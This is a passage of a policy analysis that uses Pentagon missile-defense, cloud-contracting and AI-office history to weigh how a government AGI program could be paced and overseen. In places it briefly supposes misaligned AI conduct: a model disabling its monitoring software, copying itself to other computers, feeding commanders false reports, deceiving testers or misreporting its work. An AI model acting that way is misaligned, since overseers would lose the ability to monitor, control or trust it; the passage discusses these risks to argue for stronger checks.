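Firing several interceptors at each warhead works only if they fail independently, as with paired safeguards on a nuclear weapon. If each independently hits 60 percent of the time, four of them will all miss only about 3 percent of the time. But suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a shared fault makes them all miss, and that otherwise each hits 75 percent of the time. Each still hits 60 percent of the time overall, but all four now miss about 20 percent of the time. Firing four at each warhead would also use up all 44 interceptors on 11 warheads.

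The agency took the same risk with a third version of the kill vehicle, starting production before the first intercept test. GAO criticized this as contrary to good practice, Space.com reported. This time the approach worked, and the new version hit its target in 2017. The agency also attempted a more thorough redesign, but its cost more than tripled and its schedule slipped by over four years before the Pentagon canceled it in 2019, according to Defense Daily.

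### The intercept record

Between 1999 and the end of 2023, the interceptors hit the target in 12 of 20 tests, not counting a 2007 test in which the target itself failed.

| Years | Tests | Hits | Interceptors on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2002 | 8 | 5 | None |
| 2004–2005 | 2 | 0 | The first few |
| 2006–2008 | 3 | 3 | A growing number |
| 2010–2013 | 3 | 0 | About 30, some with the newer kill vehicle |
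| 2014–2023 | 4 | 4 | 30, rising to 44 |

The last four tests all hit their targets, which is encouraging. The National Interest's *Missile Defense in Trouble?* describes one of them, the March 2019 test, which was the first to fire two interceptors at a single long-range missile. But an interceptor that missed half the time would still have about a 1 in 16 chance of hitting four times in a row, and at four tests in nine years, it will take a long time to learn how reliable the interceptors are.

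In early 2016 the test office said the system could defend the country against a limited attack from North Korea or Iran. Within weeks GAO found that the tests were "insufficient to demonstrate that an operationally useful defense capability exists", as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Both could be right, since the system might work even though the tests hadn't shown it.

### Was it better than nothing?

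Rumsfeld told reporters that the first interceptors would provide a limited defense against a small number of missiles, "which is better than nothing". He also expected the military to learn by deploying the interceptors and using them, as it had with the Predator drone, which flew missions in Afghanistan before it had finished its tests.

The first argument is fairly strong. A country with no defense against a missile gains something from an interceptor that works half the time, and an enemy who can't be sure its missile will get through may hesitate to launch. In hindsight the hurry looks less necessary, because North Korea did not test an intercontinental missile until 2017, thirteen years after the first interceptor went into its silo. But Rumsfeld could not have known that, and his decision would have looked wise if the threat had arrived in 2006.

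His second argument is weaker. The Air Force learned a great deal from the Predator because crews flew it constantly. An interceptor sits in a silo, where crews can learn about maintenance and alert procedures but not whether it will hit a warhead. They learn that from flight tests, which were falling behind schedule.

It is harder to say how much of the trouble came from the exemptions. The Project On Government Oversight's own examples include weapons that failed long before 2002. In the early 1980s, for instance, the Army ordered 146 Sergeant York antiaircraft guns that could not reliably find or hit their targets. A presidential deadline would have put pressure on any agency, exempt or not. But the exemptions did remove officials who might have objected and requirements they could have cited.

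In 2020, after 18 years and more than $174 billion, the Pentagon decided it had given the agency too much freedom and took some of it back. The under secretary for acquisition, rather than the agency's director, now decides whether a major program can move to its next phase, and the agency must obtain independent cost estimates. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2021) supports most of these changes but also calls for the forces that use the system to set detailed requirements from the start. The research under secretary, who would probably be in charge of an AGI program, disagreed.

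### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the much larger missile shield that President Trump ordered in 2025, has separately received several of the freedoms in Rumsfeld's exemption, though the Pentagon does not appear to have published an equally broad exemption for it. The program's manager, General Michael Guetlein, bypasses the usual chain of command and reports directly to the deputy secretary (Sherman 2025, *Guetlein given direct line to deputy secretary*). The Missile Defense Agency had already combined its ordinary and special contracting powers in a single arrangement before the program started.

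Golden Dome has also largely avoided the annual budget process. Albon's *The Challenge of Funding Golden Dome* reports that the Pentagon has relied on reconciliation to fund the $185 billion program, which received $25 billion that way in 2025. This got the work moving quickly, but Guetlein has warned that uncertainty about the next round could slow it. Congress would find it harder to steer an AGI program funded this way, since the yearly budget is where legislators could most easily reserve money for alignment.

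Golden Dome needs fewer exemptions than its predecessor did because the general rules are now looser. The Pentagon is abolishing its joint requirements process for all weapons (Wiley law firm, *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base*). Marcia Holmes, Golden Dome's deputy director, told investors in February 2026 that the department was deliberately using the program to try out its acquisition reforms (Erwin 2026, *Pentagon casts Golden Dome as model for faster, risk-tolerant defense buying*). So a new AGI agency might start with many of the freedoms that Rumsfeld had to grant as special exemptions.

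It is too early to judge the results. The first large tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026), which is a sensible place to begin. But a Space Command official told GAO in June 2026 that work had stopped on a policy for how users shape missile defense requirements, amid announcements about Golden Dome and acquisition reform. In August the test office took its public reports offline (Terrill, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). Senators have also questioned whether the shield would work and what it would cost, which the Congressional Budget Office puts at up to $1.2 trillion over 20 years (Novelly, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*, 2026).

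### When failure is worse than nothing

When an interceptor fails, the warhead arrives just as it would have with no defense. The money is wasted, and a president who trusted the system too much may have taken foolish risks, but the failure itself adds little to the danger. This is why Rumsfeld could defend a system that had missed in three of its eight tests.

Rumsfeld's reasoning does not carry over to AGI, because a misaligned AGI could disable the software that monitors it, copy itself to other computers or feed commanders false reports. Suppose an aligned system would bring a benefit of 1 and a misaligned one a loss of 20. Fielding it would then be better than fielding nothing only if the chance of alignment exceeded 20/21, or about 95 percent. A failed interceptor causes almost no loss, so almost any chance of success is enough to justify fielding one, leaving aside what it costs.

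In other ways spiral development suits AI better than it suits rockets. Engineers can update a model in days, but they have to pull an interceptor out of its silo to repair it. People would also use an AGI all the time, so its ordinary mistakes would show up quickly, as the Predator's did. Other faults could stay hidden despite daily use, like those in an interceptor sitting unused in its silo.

### Who could order a delay

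In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The Missile Defense Agency never made such a decision in its rush to meet its 2004 deadline. Anthropic's chief executive explained the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key paragraph. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei wrote that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

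One company's account of its own restraint is modest evidence. Nobody knows yet what the six weeks will achieve, and companies can also choose not to wait. Amodei seems to see the problem, since the same essay calls for laws that would pace AI development and require companies to admit outside evaluators. Still, the decision shows that a private laboratory under heavy commercial pressure can stop before anything has gone wrong.

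The Pentagon is used to delays much longer than six weeks; the redesigned kill vehicle fell four years behind. But the Missile Defense Agency's delays mostly followed failures, and an official who wants to wait as a precaution has no failed test to cite. Sandia's engineers had no accident to cite either, which helps explain why the SRAM-A missiles stayed on bombers for so long.

The checks might also come too late. Under Rumsfeld's directive, a system needed outside approval only when it was ready to leave development, and until then the director was largely in charge. Training an AGI is development, so the program might take its most dangerous step before anyone outside had to agree to it. The director could postpone a training run, as Amodei did. But Amodei was moving a date his own company had set, while the Missile Defense Agency's director was working to a deadline set by the president.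 A director in that position could delay tests without much trouble but would need the White House's consent to move the deadline.

The deputy secretary, the secretary and the president could also order a delay, but each would probably hear about the problem from the director, who has a deadline to meet. If the program reported as Golden Dome does, the news would reach them through a single conversation between its manager and the deputy secretary.

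Congress could give the power to an official outside the agency. The 2020 reforms are a partial precedent, because they required such an official to approve a program's move from one phase to the next. For AGI, the official would need to approve each large training run before it began, and should be able to delay it for a fixed period, perhaps six weeks, without first proving that the system was dangerous. The program would have to keep its funding during the delay, or its staff would learn to hide their doubts. A president could still overrule the official, but only after hearing the objection.

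## The JEDI cloud contract: how the Pentagon buys computing power

Frontier laboratories train their models on tens of thousands of chips or more, and a Pentagon AGI program would have to buy or rent a similar number under federal contracting rules. The closest large precedent is the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, a contract to rent storage and computing power over the internet from a commercial "cloud" provider. In September 2017 the Pentagon decided to seek a department-wide cloud, but work under a contract for one did not begin until March 2023.

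JEDI is an imperfect analogy for buying an AGI laboratory's computing power. The department wanted JEDI for ordinary data and software, in offices and on battlefields, whereas an AGI laboratory would need a great many chips working together on one job. But both purchases would go through much the same budget process and contracting rules, and would probably attract the same few bidders.

### From a need to a contract

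Officials first have to describe what they need. For JEDI, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff signed a memo in December 2017 that set out what the armed forces wanted from a cloud.

The department also has to secure the money, and it usually settles its budget requests about two years before it can spend the funds. Suppose an AGI laboratory found in December 2026 that it needed another 100,000 chips. The department would already be finishing its request for fiscal 2028, so the first budget the laboratory could properly influence would be the one for fiscal 2029, which begins in October 2028. The laboratory would wait 22 months to order its chips, or longer if Congress passed its spending bills late, because temporary funding usually excludes new programs. The department can move some money between programs sooner, but large transfers need permission from Congress.

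Congress can attach conditions to the money it appropriates. It barred the department from spending fiscal 2019 funds on moving data to JEDI until 90 days after the secretary submitted a cloud strategy and a plan for tracking cloud spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD’s Cloud Strategy and the JEDI Cloud Procurement* (2019). The department submitted both in January 2019.

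The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government contracts, normally requires an open competition. JEDI was a contract that fixed terms in advance and let offices place orders as needed. For such contracts, officials are supposed to choose several winners where practicable, and they must justify in writing a very large award to one company.

A company that objects to the terms or result of a competition can protest to the Government Accountability Office. If the office rejects the protest, the company can take the same complaint to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims. Critics call this a "second bite at the apple", and in 2018 Congress told the department to study how often it happens, according to a Congressional Research Service paper that the National Security Archive holds.

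### Why the Pentagon wanted a single winner

By May 2018 the department had more than 500 cloud projects and had bought, managed and secured each one individually. Defense Secretary James Mattis worried that these systems could not share information and that many were insecure. He told his deputy, Patrick Shanahan, to solve the problem, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020), the fullest account of the purchase. Shanahan started the JEDI project with a memo on September 13, 2017.

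JEDI would have gone to one company for up to ten years, with a ceiling of $10 billion. The contracting officer argued that a single winner would offer better terms, and that running several contracts would cost more than it was worth. Opponents thought a single award would shut out competitors for years. Supporters pointed out that the department was asking for software and data it could later move to another provider.

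The ceiling limited how much the department could order, and the department was obliged to spend only $1 million. But because only one company would win the contract, the losers had good reason to sue. Suppose a company expected to make $1 billion in profit from JEDI and a lawsuit would cost $10 million. Suing would be worthwhile if it raised the company's chance of winning by more than one percentage point.

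### Sixty-six months

The department published its final request for bids on July 26, 2018, and Oracle protested eleven days later. The GAO took 100 days to reject the protest. Oracle then sued, admitted that it could not meet one of the pass-or-fail requirements, and lost in July 2019. By then only Amazon and Microsoft remained in the competition. That month President Trump said he had heard "tremendous complaints" about the contract, and the new defense secretary, Mark Esper, began a review. Esper withdrew from decisions about JEDI in October because his son worked for IBM, an earlier bidder.

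Microsoft won the contract on October 25, 2019. Amazon sued on November 22, according to a court filing by its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (2020). According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), Amazon claimed that the department had misjudged the bids and that Trump had interfered, partly because Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owned the *Washington Post*. On February 13, 2020, a judge ordered work on the contract to stop, finding that Amazon could probably show an error in one part of the evaluation.

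The department reassessed the bids and chose Microsoft again in September 2020, according to GovCon Wire's *Pentagon Upholds JEDI Cloud Contract Award to Microsoft* (2020), but work remained blocked. In April 2021 the court refused to dismiss Amazon's case (MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Motion to Dismiss JEDI Protest*). The department canceled JEDI on July 6, 2021, saying in *Future of the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure Cloud Contract* that its needs and the technology had changed. A senior official told the *New York Times* that the dispute had lasted so long that JEDI would be outdated by the time it arrived (ETCentric's *Pentagon Cancels JEDI Contract, Reveals New Cloud Initiative*).

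For the replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), the department at first thought only Amazon and Microsoft could do the work, but it kept looking and added Google and Oracle. It planned to award the contract in April 2022 but delayed the award until December (ITPro, *Pentagon delays awarding JWCC contract until December*). On December 7, the four companies won shares of the contract, worth up to $9 billion in total (Copp and O'Brien, 2022, *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*). The first orders were worth up to $3.8 million for each company (Defense Daily, *DISA Awards Initial Task Orders Under $9 Billion Enterprise Cloud Program*).

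| Stage | Dates | Months (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to final request for bids | September 13, 2017, to July 26, 2018 | 10 |
| Request for bids to Microsoft's award | July 26, 2018, to October 25, 2019 | 15 |
| Microsoft's award to cancellation | October 25, 2019, to July 6, 2021 | 20 |
| Cancellation to the four-company contract | July 6, 2021, to December 7, 2022 | 17 |
| Four-company contract to first work | December 7, 2022, to March 24, 2023 | 4 |
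| **Total** | | **66** |

AI changed a great deal in those 66 months. When Shanahan signed his memo, the neural network design behind today's chatbots was three months old. OpenAI released ChatGPT a week before the department awarded the replacement contract, and GPT-4 ten days before work under it began. GPT-5 followed 29 months later, in August 2025. By October 2026, less than 15 months after GPT-5, outside researchers were testing GPT-6. A purchase that took as long as JEDI would therefore span at least two generations of OpenAI's models at the older pace, and more than four at the newer one.

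Computing needs grow even faster. The computing used to train notable models doubles about every five months, according to Stanford researchers cited in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). If that rate held for 66 months, it would double about 13 times, to more than 9,000 times its starting level. An official writing the requirement at the beginning would have had to foresee this growth or leave the quantity open.

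Amazon's lawsuit caused only part of the delay. The department had already taken 25 months to choose Microsoft, nearly as long as OpenAI took to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

### How small JEDI looks now

Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That is about eight times the most the Pentagon could have spent on JEDI in ten years, and the department expected to spend only about $210 million in the first two. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic will not spend all of its money on computing and the department had other computing contracts, but it gives some idea of how much larger than JEDI an AGI program's orders would have to be.

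JEDI's successors are still small by the standards of frontier laboratories. *DISA Reports Growth in JWCC Cloud Orders* (Perez) reports that defense offices had ordered more than $3.9 billion of services through the four-company contract by the end of fiscal 2025, a respectable figure for a contract less than three years old. *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* (Edwards, 2026) puts the next version's ceiling at $21.6 billion over ten years, or a little over $2 billion a year.

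The department could afford more. Anthropic's $81 billion would be about 6 percent of the $1.4 trillion a year that the Pentagon's resources are heading toward. But Anthropic's managers can commit their money as soon as they have it, while a Pentagon program head would have to justify a similar sum to the deputy secretary and then to Congress, probably over several years.

Among the cloud suppliers, Google builds frontier models, and Amazon and Microsoft own large stakes in companies that do. A Pentagon AGI laboratory that rented computers from them would depend on its competitors, and each company would have a commercial reason to care who won the contract.

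### Ways around the slow path

The simplest shortcut for an AGI program is to order through the existing four-company contract, since most of the 66 months would not have to be repeated. But an existing contract limits what the buyer can ask for. The GAO describes a disaster-planning project at the Federal Emergency Management Agency whose managers could not complete a new contract in time, so they used an old one and had no way to require the vendor to test the AI system after the award. The right to require such testing could be the most important term in an AGI program's contract.

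Other transaction agreements are exempt from most federal procurement rules. Congress allows the department to use them for research, prototypes and, under certain conditions, production. They appeal to technology companies that do not want to set up special government accounting systems or give up intellectual property. The department signed them with four leading AI companies in July 2025. The GAO warns that they can reduce accountability and transparency. Competitors have less ability to protest, and officials may keep less complete records of why they chose a supplier and what they asked it to prove.

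Officials can also use simplified procedures to buy things that companies already sell to the public, which suits standard cloud services and finished AI models. But JEDI was a purchase of commercial services, and these procedures did not prevent the lawsuits. Buyers of commercial products also tend to accept the seller's terms. The GAO found that when a vendor offers an unrequested AI feature, the agency gets it quickly but may have no contract terms covering "model drift", a gradual loss of reliability.

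A DX rating, which puts an order ahead of a factory's other work, would shorten the wait for chips. The program would still need an appropriation and a contract, because the rating doesn't provide money or determine the supplier. Customers whose orders the rating displaced would have little chance to object.

A program could combine these shortcuts by using an other transaction agreement to build a prototype data center, obtaining a DX rating for its chips, and paying for everything through reconciliation, as the department has largely done with Golden Dome. It might then begin training before Congress had held an ordinary budget hearing on it.

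### What the 2025 overhaul changed

On November 7, 2025, Hegseth declared the old acquisition system "dead" (Swabb, Olsen and colleagues, *Defense Acquisition System Reforms*, 2025). It became the Warfighting Acquisition System, which Covington's *From DAS to WAS* (2025) describes as being on a "wartime footing". The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) identifies "speed to capability" as the new guiding principle. Hegseth gave senior managers responsibility for whole portfolios of related programs, with more freedom to shift effort among them, and told them to look to commercial products first.

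*Unleashing the Warfighting Acquisition System* makes a good case for change. It argues that companies routinely show the department impressive prototypes that rarely become equipment in the field, while commanders depend on 30-year-old systems that are often out of order. A manager who oversees a whole portfolio can drop a failing project and back a better one without starting again, which would suit a fast-moving field like AI.

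Hegseth could not change the parts of the process that Congress controls. The department still needs appropriations, and statutes establish the basic duty to compete contracts and the right to protest. Trump ordered a separate rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation in April 2025, meant to reduce it largely to what statutes require, but the rewrite cannot change the statutes.

In *The Department of War’s New Acquisition Strategy* (2025), published in the month of Hegseth's speech, the law firm Venable wrote that it was "really hard to tell" what the changes would mean for contractors. A year later there is still little evidence that the department buys computing faster. In 2026 the Army opened an online store where soldiers can compare small drones, order them and leave feedback (Host, *5 Ways the Army’s New ‘Amazon-Like’ UAS Marketplace Matters*, 2026). The store could well speed up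 the purchase of finished drones, but it is a poor guide to buying a computing cluster that hasn't been designed yet.

The successor to the four-company cloud contract is a better test, and so far it has gone slowly. Albon's *DISA eyes more vendors, faster contracts for joint cloud successor* (2024) reported that officials were in the early stages of planning it in August 2024. They later aimed to request bids by the end of March 2026. On March 24 the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, described its benefits to senators (MeriTalk, *DOD CIO Says JWCC Next Will Improve Cloud Oversight*), but the request did not appear until September 8, more than five months late. Going from early planning to a request for bids thus took about two years, compared with ten months for JEDI. However, defense offices could keep ordering through the existing contract, so they were not waiting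 for a first cloud as they had been in 2018.

The GAO's audit of AI purchases, published in April 2026, found that officials at all five agencies it examined, including the Pentagon, thought traditional buying schedules were too slow to keep up with AI. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs said a standard contract could take two years to award, by which time the technology was no longer innovative. Most of the purchases in the audit began before Hegseth's overhaul, so it provides little evidence of whether he has fixed the problem. The GAO also found that the Pentagon was not systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases, which will make any improvement harder to show.

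### Who can object, and about what

Slow procurement could cripple an AGI program. In June 2019 Dana Deasy, then the department's chief information officer, warned that further delay to JEDI would harm troops and hold up commanders' plans (Eversden 2019, *Massive Pentagon cloud contract could be awarded soon*). But Deasy was defending a program he ran, and some offices found computing power elsewhere. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which later became part of the CDAO, used an Air Force cloud from 2020 while it waited for JEDI, according to CSIS's *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI*. An AGI laboratory could not borrow computing power so easily, because no other office would have a frontier-scale cluster to spare. While it waited, its best researchers would probably leave for a company that had one.

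But the long process also gave people many chances to object, and some of them found real problems. *Pentagon updates its JEDI cloud solicitation* (Bur, 2018) reported that companies asked so many questions about the first draft contract that the department published 1,030 answers. Oracle's complaints drew attention to Deap Ubhi, an official who had worked on the early stages of JEDI while secretly negotiating a job with Amazon. Another official, Stacy Cummings, owned Microsoft stock when she joined discussions about whether to change the competition. The DoD Office of Inspector General concluded that neither official had affected the result.

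The inspector general could not fully determine the White House's role. The people who scored the bids reported no outside pressure, but Pentagon lawyers told several senior witnesses not to answer questions about their contacts with the White House. Amazon's lawsuit might have forced some answers, but the case ended when the department canceled JEDI, without a ruling on whether Trump had interfered.

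The objectors also turned out to be right, or at least early, about the main design choice. Oracle and IBM had attacked the single-winner plan in 2018, and House appropriators wanted the department to move toward several suppliers in 2019. The department came to agree in 2021. The inspector general considered the original choice reasonable, and it may have been, given how much cloud technology changed afterward. Still, a faster process would have committed the department to one supplier before it learned that it wanted several.

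None of this would help much with alignment, because the objections were about money, fairness and competition. Only a company with a direct economic interest in a contract can file a bid protest. Amazon stopped work on JEDI for more than a year over a probable scoring error, but an alignment researcher with evidence that a system was deceiving its testers would have no right to delay an order for chips.

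A slow purchase might give alignment researchers more time by accident, but most of the delay would come before the laboratory had a large model for them to study. Rival companies and countries would also keep training their own models. A six-week pause after a worrying result would probably help researchers more than a two-year wait for a contract.

Congress could therefore shorten the competition and still keep the safety checks. It could adapt the condition it placed on JEDI's funds and withhold money for chips until the department submitted a plan for measuring alignment. Contracts could guarantee outside testers access to the finished system. A rushed program could easily lose both checks. Congress might provide the money through reconciliation without the condition, and the program might rely on an old contract or a vendor's standard terms that don't guarantee access.

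The program could also rent the computing for each large training run through a separate order under a standing contract. The outside official with the power to delay training could then approve each run by signing its order, or delay it by withholding the signature. Signing would take minutes when nobody had doubts. The official would have difficulty recruiting technical staff, though, since agencies told the GAO that they struggle to find such people even for ordinary AI purchases.

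This check would work only while the program rented its computers. A laboratory with its own data center, such as the cluster on a military base that the Special Competitive Studies Project proposed, could begin a training run without buying anything. The outside official would then need control over the cluster, including the ability to see and stop running jobs.

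## The Chief Digital and AI Office and its responsible-AI staff

An outside official with the power to delay training runs would need a capable staff, but the Pentagon has struggled to fill even the small team that promotes trustworthy AI inside the department. The team belongs to the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), one of the candidate homes for an AGI program. A GAO audit of the team's work, published in October 2026, is the most direct measurement so far of how safety staff fare in a Pentagon AI office under orders to move quickly.

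### From Project Maven to the CDAO

Deputy Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video, which the military was collecting faster than analysts could watch it. Maven's software picks out objects in images and video and points analysts to unusual activity in near real time, according to GAO's October audit, *Artificial Intelligence*. Companies, including Google, did much of the technical work. In 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract after thousands of its employees protested.

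The Defense Department created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018. The center coordinated AI projects worth more than $15 million a year and started with practical problems such as predicting when equipment would need maintenance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). In December 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the center to merge with the department's data office, its analytics office and a team of software specialists. The combined office, the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), started in February 2022, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2024).

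Hicks wanted an "empowered" chief who reported directly to the deputy secretary. The CDAO was to write AI strategy and policy, remove barriers to adoption, provide shared infrastructure, spread digital tools that had already worked, and help in emergencies, none of which required it to invent new kinds of AI.

At least three people have led the office in less than five years. The first was Craig Martell, who later argued for an Apollo-style AGI program. Radha Plumb, an economist, was in charge by December 2024, and Cameron Stanley by September 2026. In November 2024, before the present administration took over, the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the Chief Digital and AI Office was overdue in producing AI policy and a plan for carrying it out.

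The next month Plumb launched the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to speed up the use of generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. It replaced a task force that had spent 16 months studying the subject. Clark reported in *DOD's Chief AI Officer Launches Rapid Capability Cell, Frontier AI Pilots* that the cell took on 15 possible uses, from advising commanders to writing software, and began with four pilot projects. The CDAO also announced $40 million for small businesses with ideas for generative AI.

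Feinberg moved the CDAO under the research under secretary on August 14, 2025, so that one official would control AI from research to deployment. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the armed forces would take the move as a sign that AI "isn't a priority". That prediction has held up poorly for AI as a whole, since Hegseth soon made it one of the department's most heavily publicized priorities.

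Shanahan was right that reporting lines matter, though. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, also once reported to the research under secretary, and senior officials reportedly thought this had "impeded its influence". Congress responded by requiring the unit's director to report directly to the secretary. It could require the same of the head of an AGI program, or of whoever checks the program's work.

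### Why the CDAO buys models instead of building them

Emil Michael, the research under secretary, told reporters in December 2025 that the CDAO would focus on working with big AI companies to deliver their models quickly. *An early look at the Pentagon's plan to deliver AI at scale* (Vincent, 2025) reports that Michael named Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI and Google, and said they were investing hundreds of billions of dollars. This division of labor is sensible, because an office that tried to duplicate the companies' research with a small fraction of their money would probably give the troops worse tools.

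The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has never trained a frontier model, which is the central task of an AGI program. Its website lists seven main projects and two large programs, all of which concern using AI, simulating combat or organizing data. Its staff know a great deal about getting software approved for military networks, and an AGI program would eventually need people like that. But it would first need several hundred researchers who could train a model and work out why it behaved as it did.

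In late 2025 the CDAO was still replacing senior leaders and technical staff who had left during the administration's cuts to the federal workforce. Michael said he had to "rebuild talent", and he set aside time each week, on "recruiting Tuesdays", to call and interview candidates.

Money for computers is more plentiful. The department has requested close to $30 billion for fiscal 2027 for AI supercomputers and related infrastructure, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). The request is for the whole department, not the CDAO, and the $4.2 billion for computing in the defense-wide budget presumably covers only part of it. Michael argued that secret work needs its own computers, cut off from other networks. Computers on the scale requested could train large models as well as run them, but he presented them as a way to expand the military's use of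 AI.

### Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026

On January 9, the Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy, a six-page memo from Hegseth to the department's leaders. He wanted an "AI-first" force and told the CDAO to start with seven "pace-setting projects".

| Project | Area | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Have elite units and technology companies find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI |
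| Agent Network | Warfighting | Use AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to help plan campaigns and run battles |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Speed up simulations that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replace fixed military postures with "dynamic pressure" as a means of deterrence |
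| GenAI.mil | Office work | Give three million staff access to leading AI models |
| Enterprise Agents | Office work | Develop a standard way to build and deploy AI agents |

Each project has one leader, who must show progress every month and present something to its intended users within six months. Every service, combatant command and defense agency had 30 days to name at least three follow-on projects of its own. Anyone who refuses a CDAO request for data has seven days to justify the refusal.

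The deadlines address a weakness in how the department is organized: the services and agencies run much of their own technology, and an office in the Pentagon can't simply tell them to modernize. FPRI (2026), a foreign policy think tank, sees the seven projects as a way to force such a divided organization to adopt AI, by making a few showpieces work and then requiring everyone else to copy them.

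Hegseth also wanted the department to use the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. Suppose a company releases a model on March 1 and the department deploys it on March 31. A team that needs six weeks to look for hidden behavior would finish on April 12, almost two weeks after people began to rely on the model. The company would have run its own tests and the public would probably have found the obvious faults, but neither would know how the model behaves with classified data or in a military command system.

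The memo lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials should eliminate when they inhibit rapid fielding. Hegseth told the research under secretary to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The same under secretary oversees the CDAO, and is therefore responsible both for delivering AI quickly and for running the board that can waive rules that slow it down.

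The board could still be useful. Some rules are pointless, and a service may repeat security checks that another service has just completed. But the people who want a waiver will point to a delayed project. Somebody would have to argue for keeping the rule, and the memo does not give anyone that job.

The funding rule may matter even more. Hegseth ordered the CDAO to measure each AI system's use and its effect on missions, and said future funding should depend mainly on those measures. This rule resembles the bonus in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. A critic in Inkstick complained that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability. That is a little unfair, because an unreliable system should do poorly on mission impact. But neither measure would reflect a fault that nobody has noticed, and looking for such faults would not improve a system's results.

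Other parts of the department have adopted Hegseth's view that delay is riskier than imperfect alignment. According to the technology site The Decoder, a later naval strategy repeats this view and calls for running language models aboard warships, even when the ships lose contact with the outside world. If a model behaved strangely while a ship was cut off, the developer could not see the behavior or answer the crew's questions about it.

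### What the strategy does to "responsible AI"

The Pentagon used the term "responsible AI" before the CDAO existed. In February 2020 it adopted ethical principles for AI, one of which is that people should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A May 2021 memo added six tenets on matters such as oversight, testing and training, and in 2022 officials turned these into a plan with 64 efforts. They expected the plan to speed up adoption, since people are quicker to use systems they trust.

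Hegseth kept the term "responsible AI" but changed its emphasis in a passage of the memo headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He rejected models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and gave the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity. He also directed the department to use models without company restrictions on lawful military uses. The passage does not mention testing, monitoring or switching systems off.

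A system that tells commanders what they want to hear is dangerous. A good benchmark for truthfulness might detect this, and it would also help alignment researchers. But a benchmark for political slant would be much easier to write, and a model could pass it while still misreporting its own work.

Hegseth did not repeal the older principles, and GAO auditors still treated them as the department's guidance in October. But the CDAO was to align all existing AI policy with the memo, so the responsible-AI staff had to revise their guidance to suit a strategy that treats many checks as obstacles.

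### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, a website that gives the department's staff access to commercial chatbots, is the strategy's most visible success. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini for sensitive but unclassified work, and later added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Lopez reported in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that Hegseth told the whole workforce to start using GenAI.mil immediately and said AI "should be your teammate".

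Few government software projects have spread as quickly as GenAI.mil. The site had 1.1 million users within two months, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026). By the end of August, the department counted 1.7 million users in a workforce of about three million, Fortune (2026) reported.

Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI every day, which seems too high. In May the department reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts since the launch (CDO Magazine, 2026), or about 44 prompts per user in more than five months. If the 1.1 million people who had joined by early February had alone sent one prompt each every working day until late May, the total would have been nearly 80 million, so many of them must use the site only occasionally.

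Most of the uses Michael described are harmless, such as writing job descriptions or drafting a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. But by June staff had also created more than 100,000 custom agents, while 50,000 people, about 3 percent of users, had signed up for training. When asked about mistakes by AI models, Michael compared the site's rules to those for web browsers. The comparison works for asking a chatbot to summarize a memo, but it fits agents less well because an agent can take a series of steps without anyone approving each one.

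GenAI.mil is good evidence that the CDAO and its new bosses can deliver a finished product to a huge organization. It doesn't show much about their ability to align models, because Google, OpenAI and xAI did that before the Pentagon received them.

### The GAO's audit

A Senate committee asked for the audit in 2024, and the GAO worked on it from that September until October 2026. Auditors read the CDAO's records, interviewed officials and surveyed ten parts of the department: the five military services, three defense agencies and two combatant commands. Each answered questions about one of its AI projects, such as a system that recognizes targets automatically. The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

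The GAO acknowledged that ten projects can't represent the whole department. CDAO officials knew of 378 AI projects in February 2026 and thought the real number was higher.

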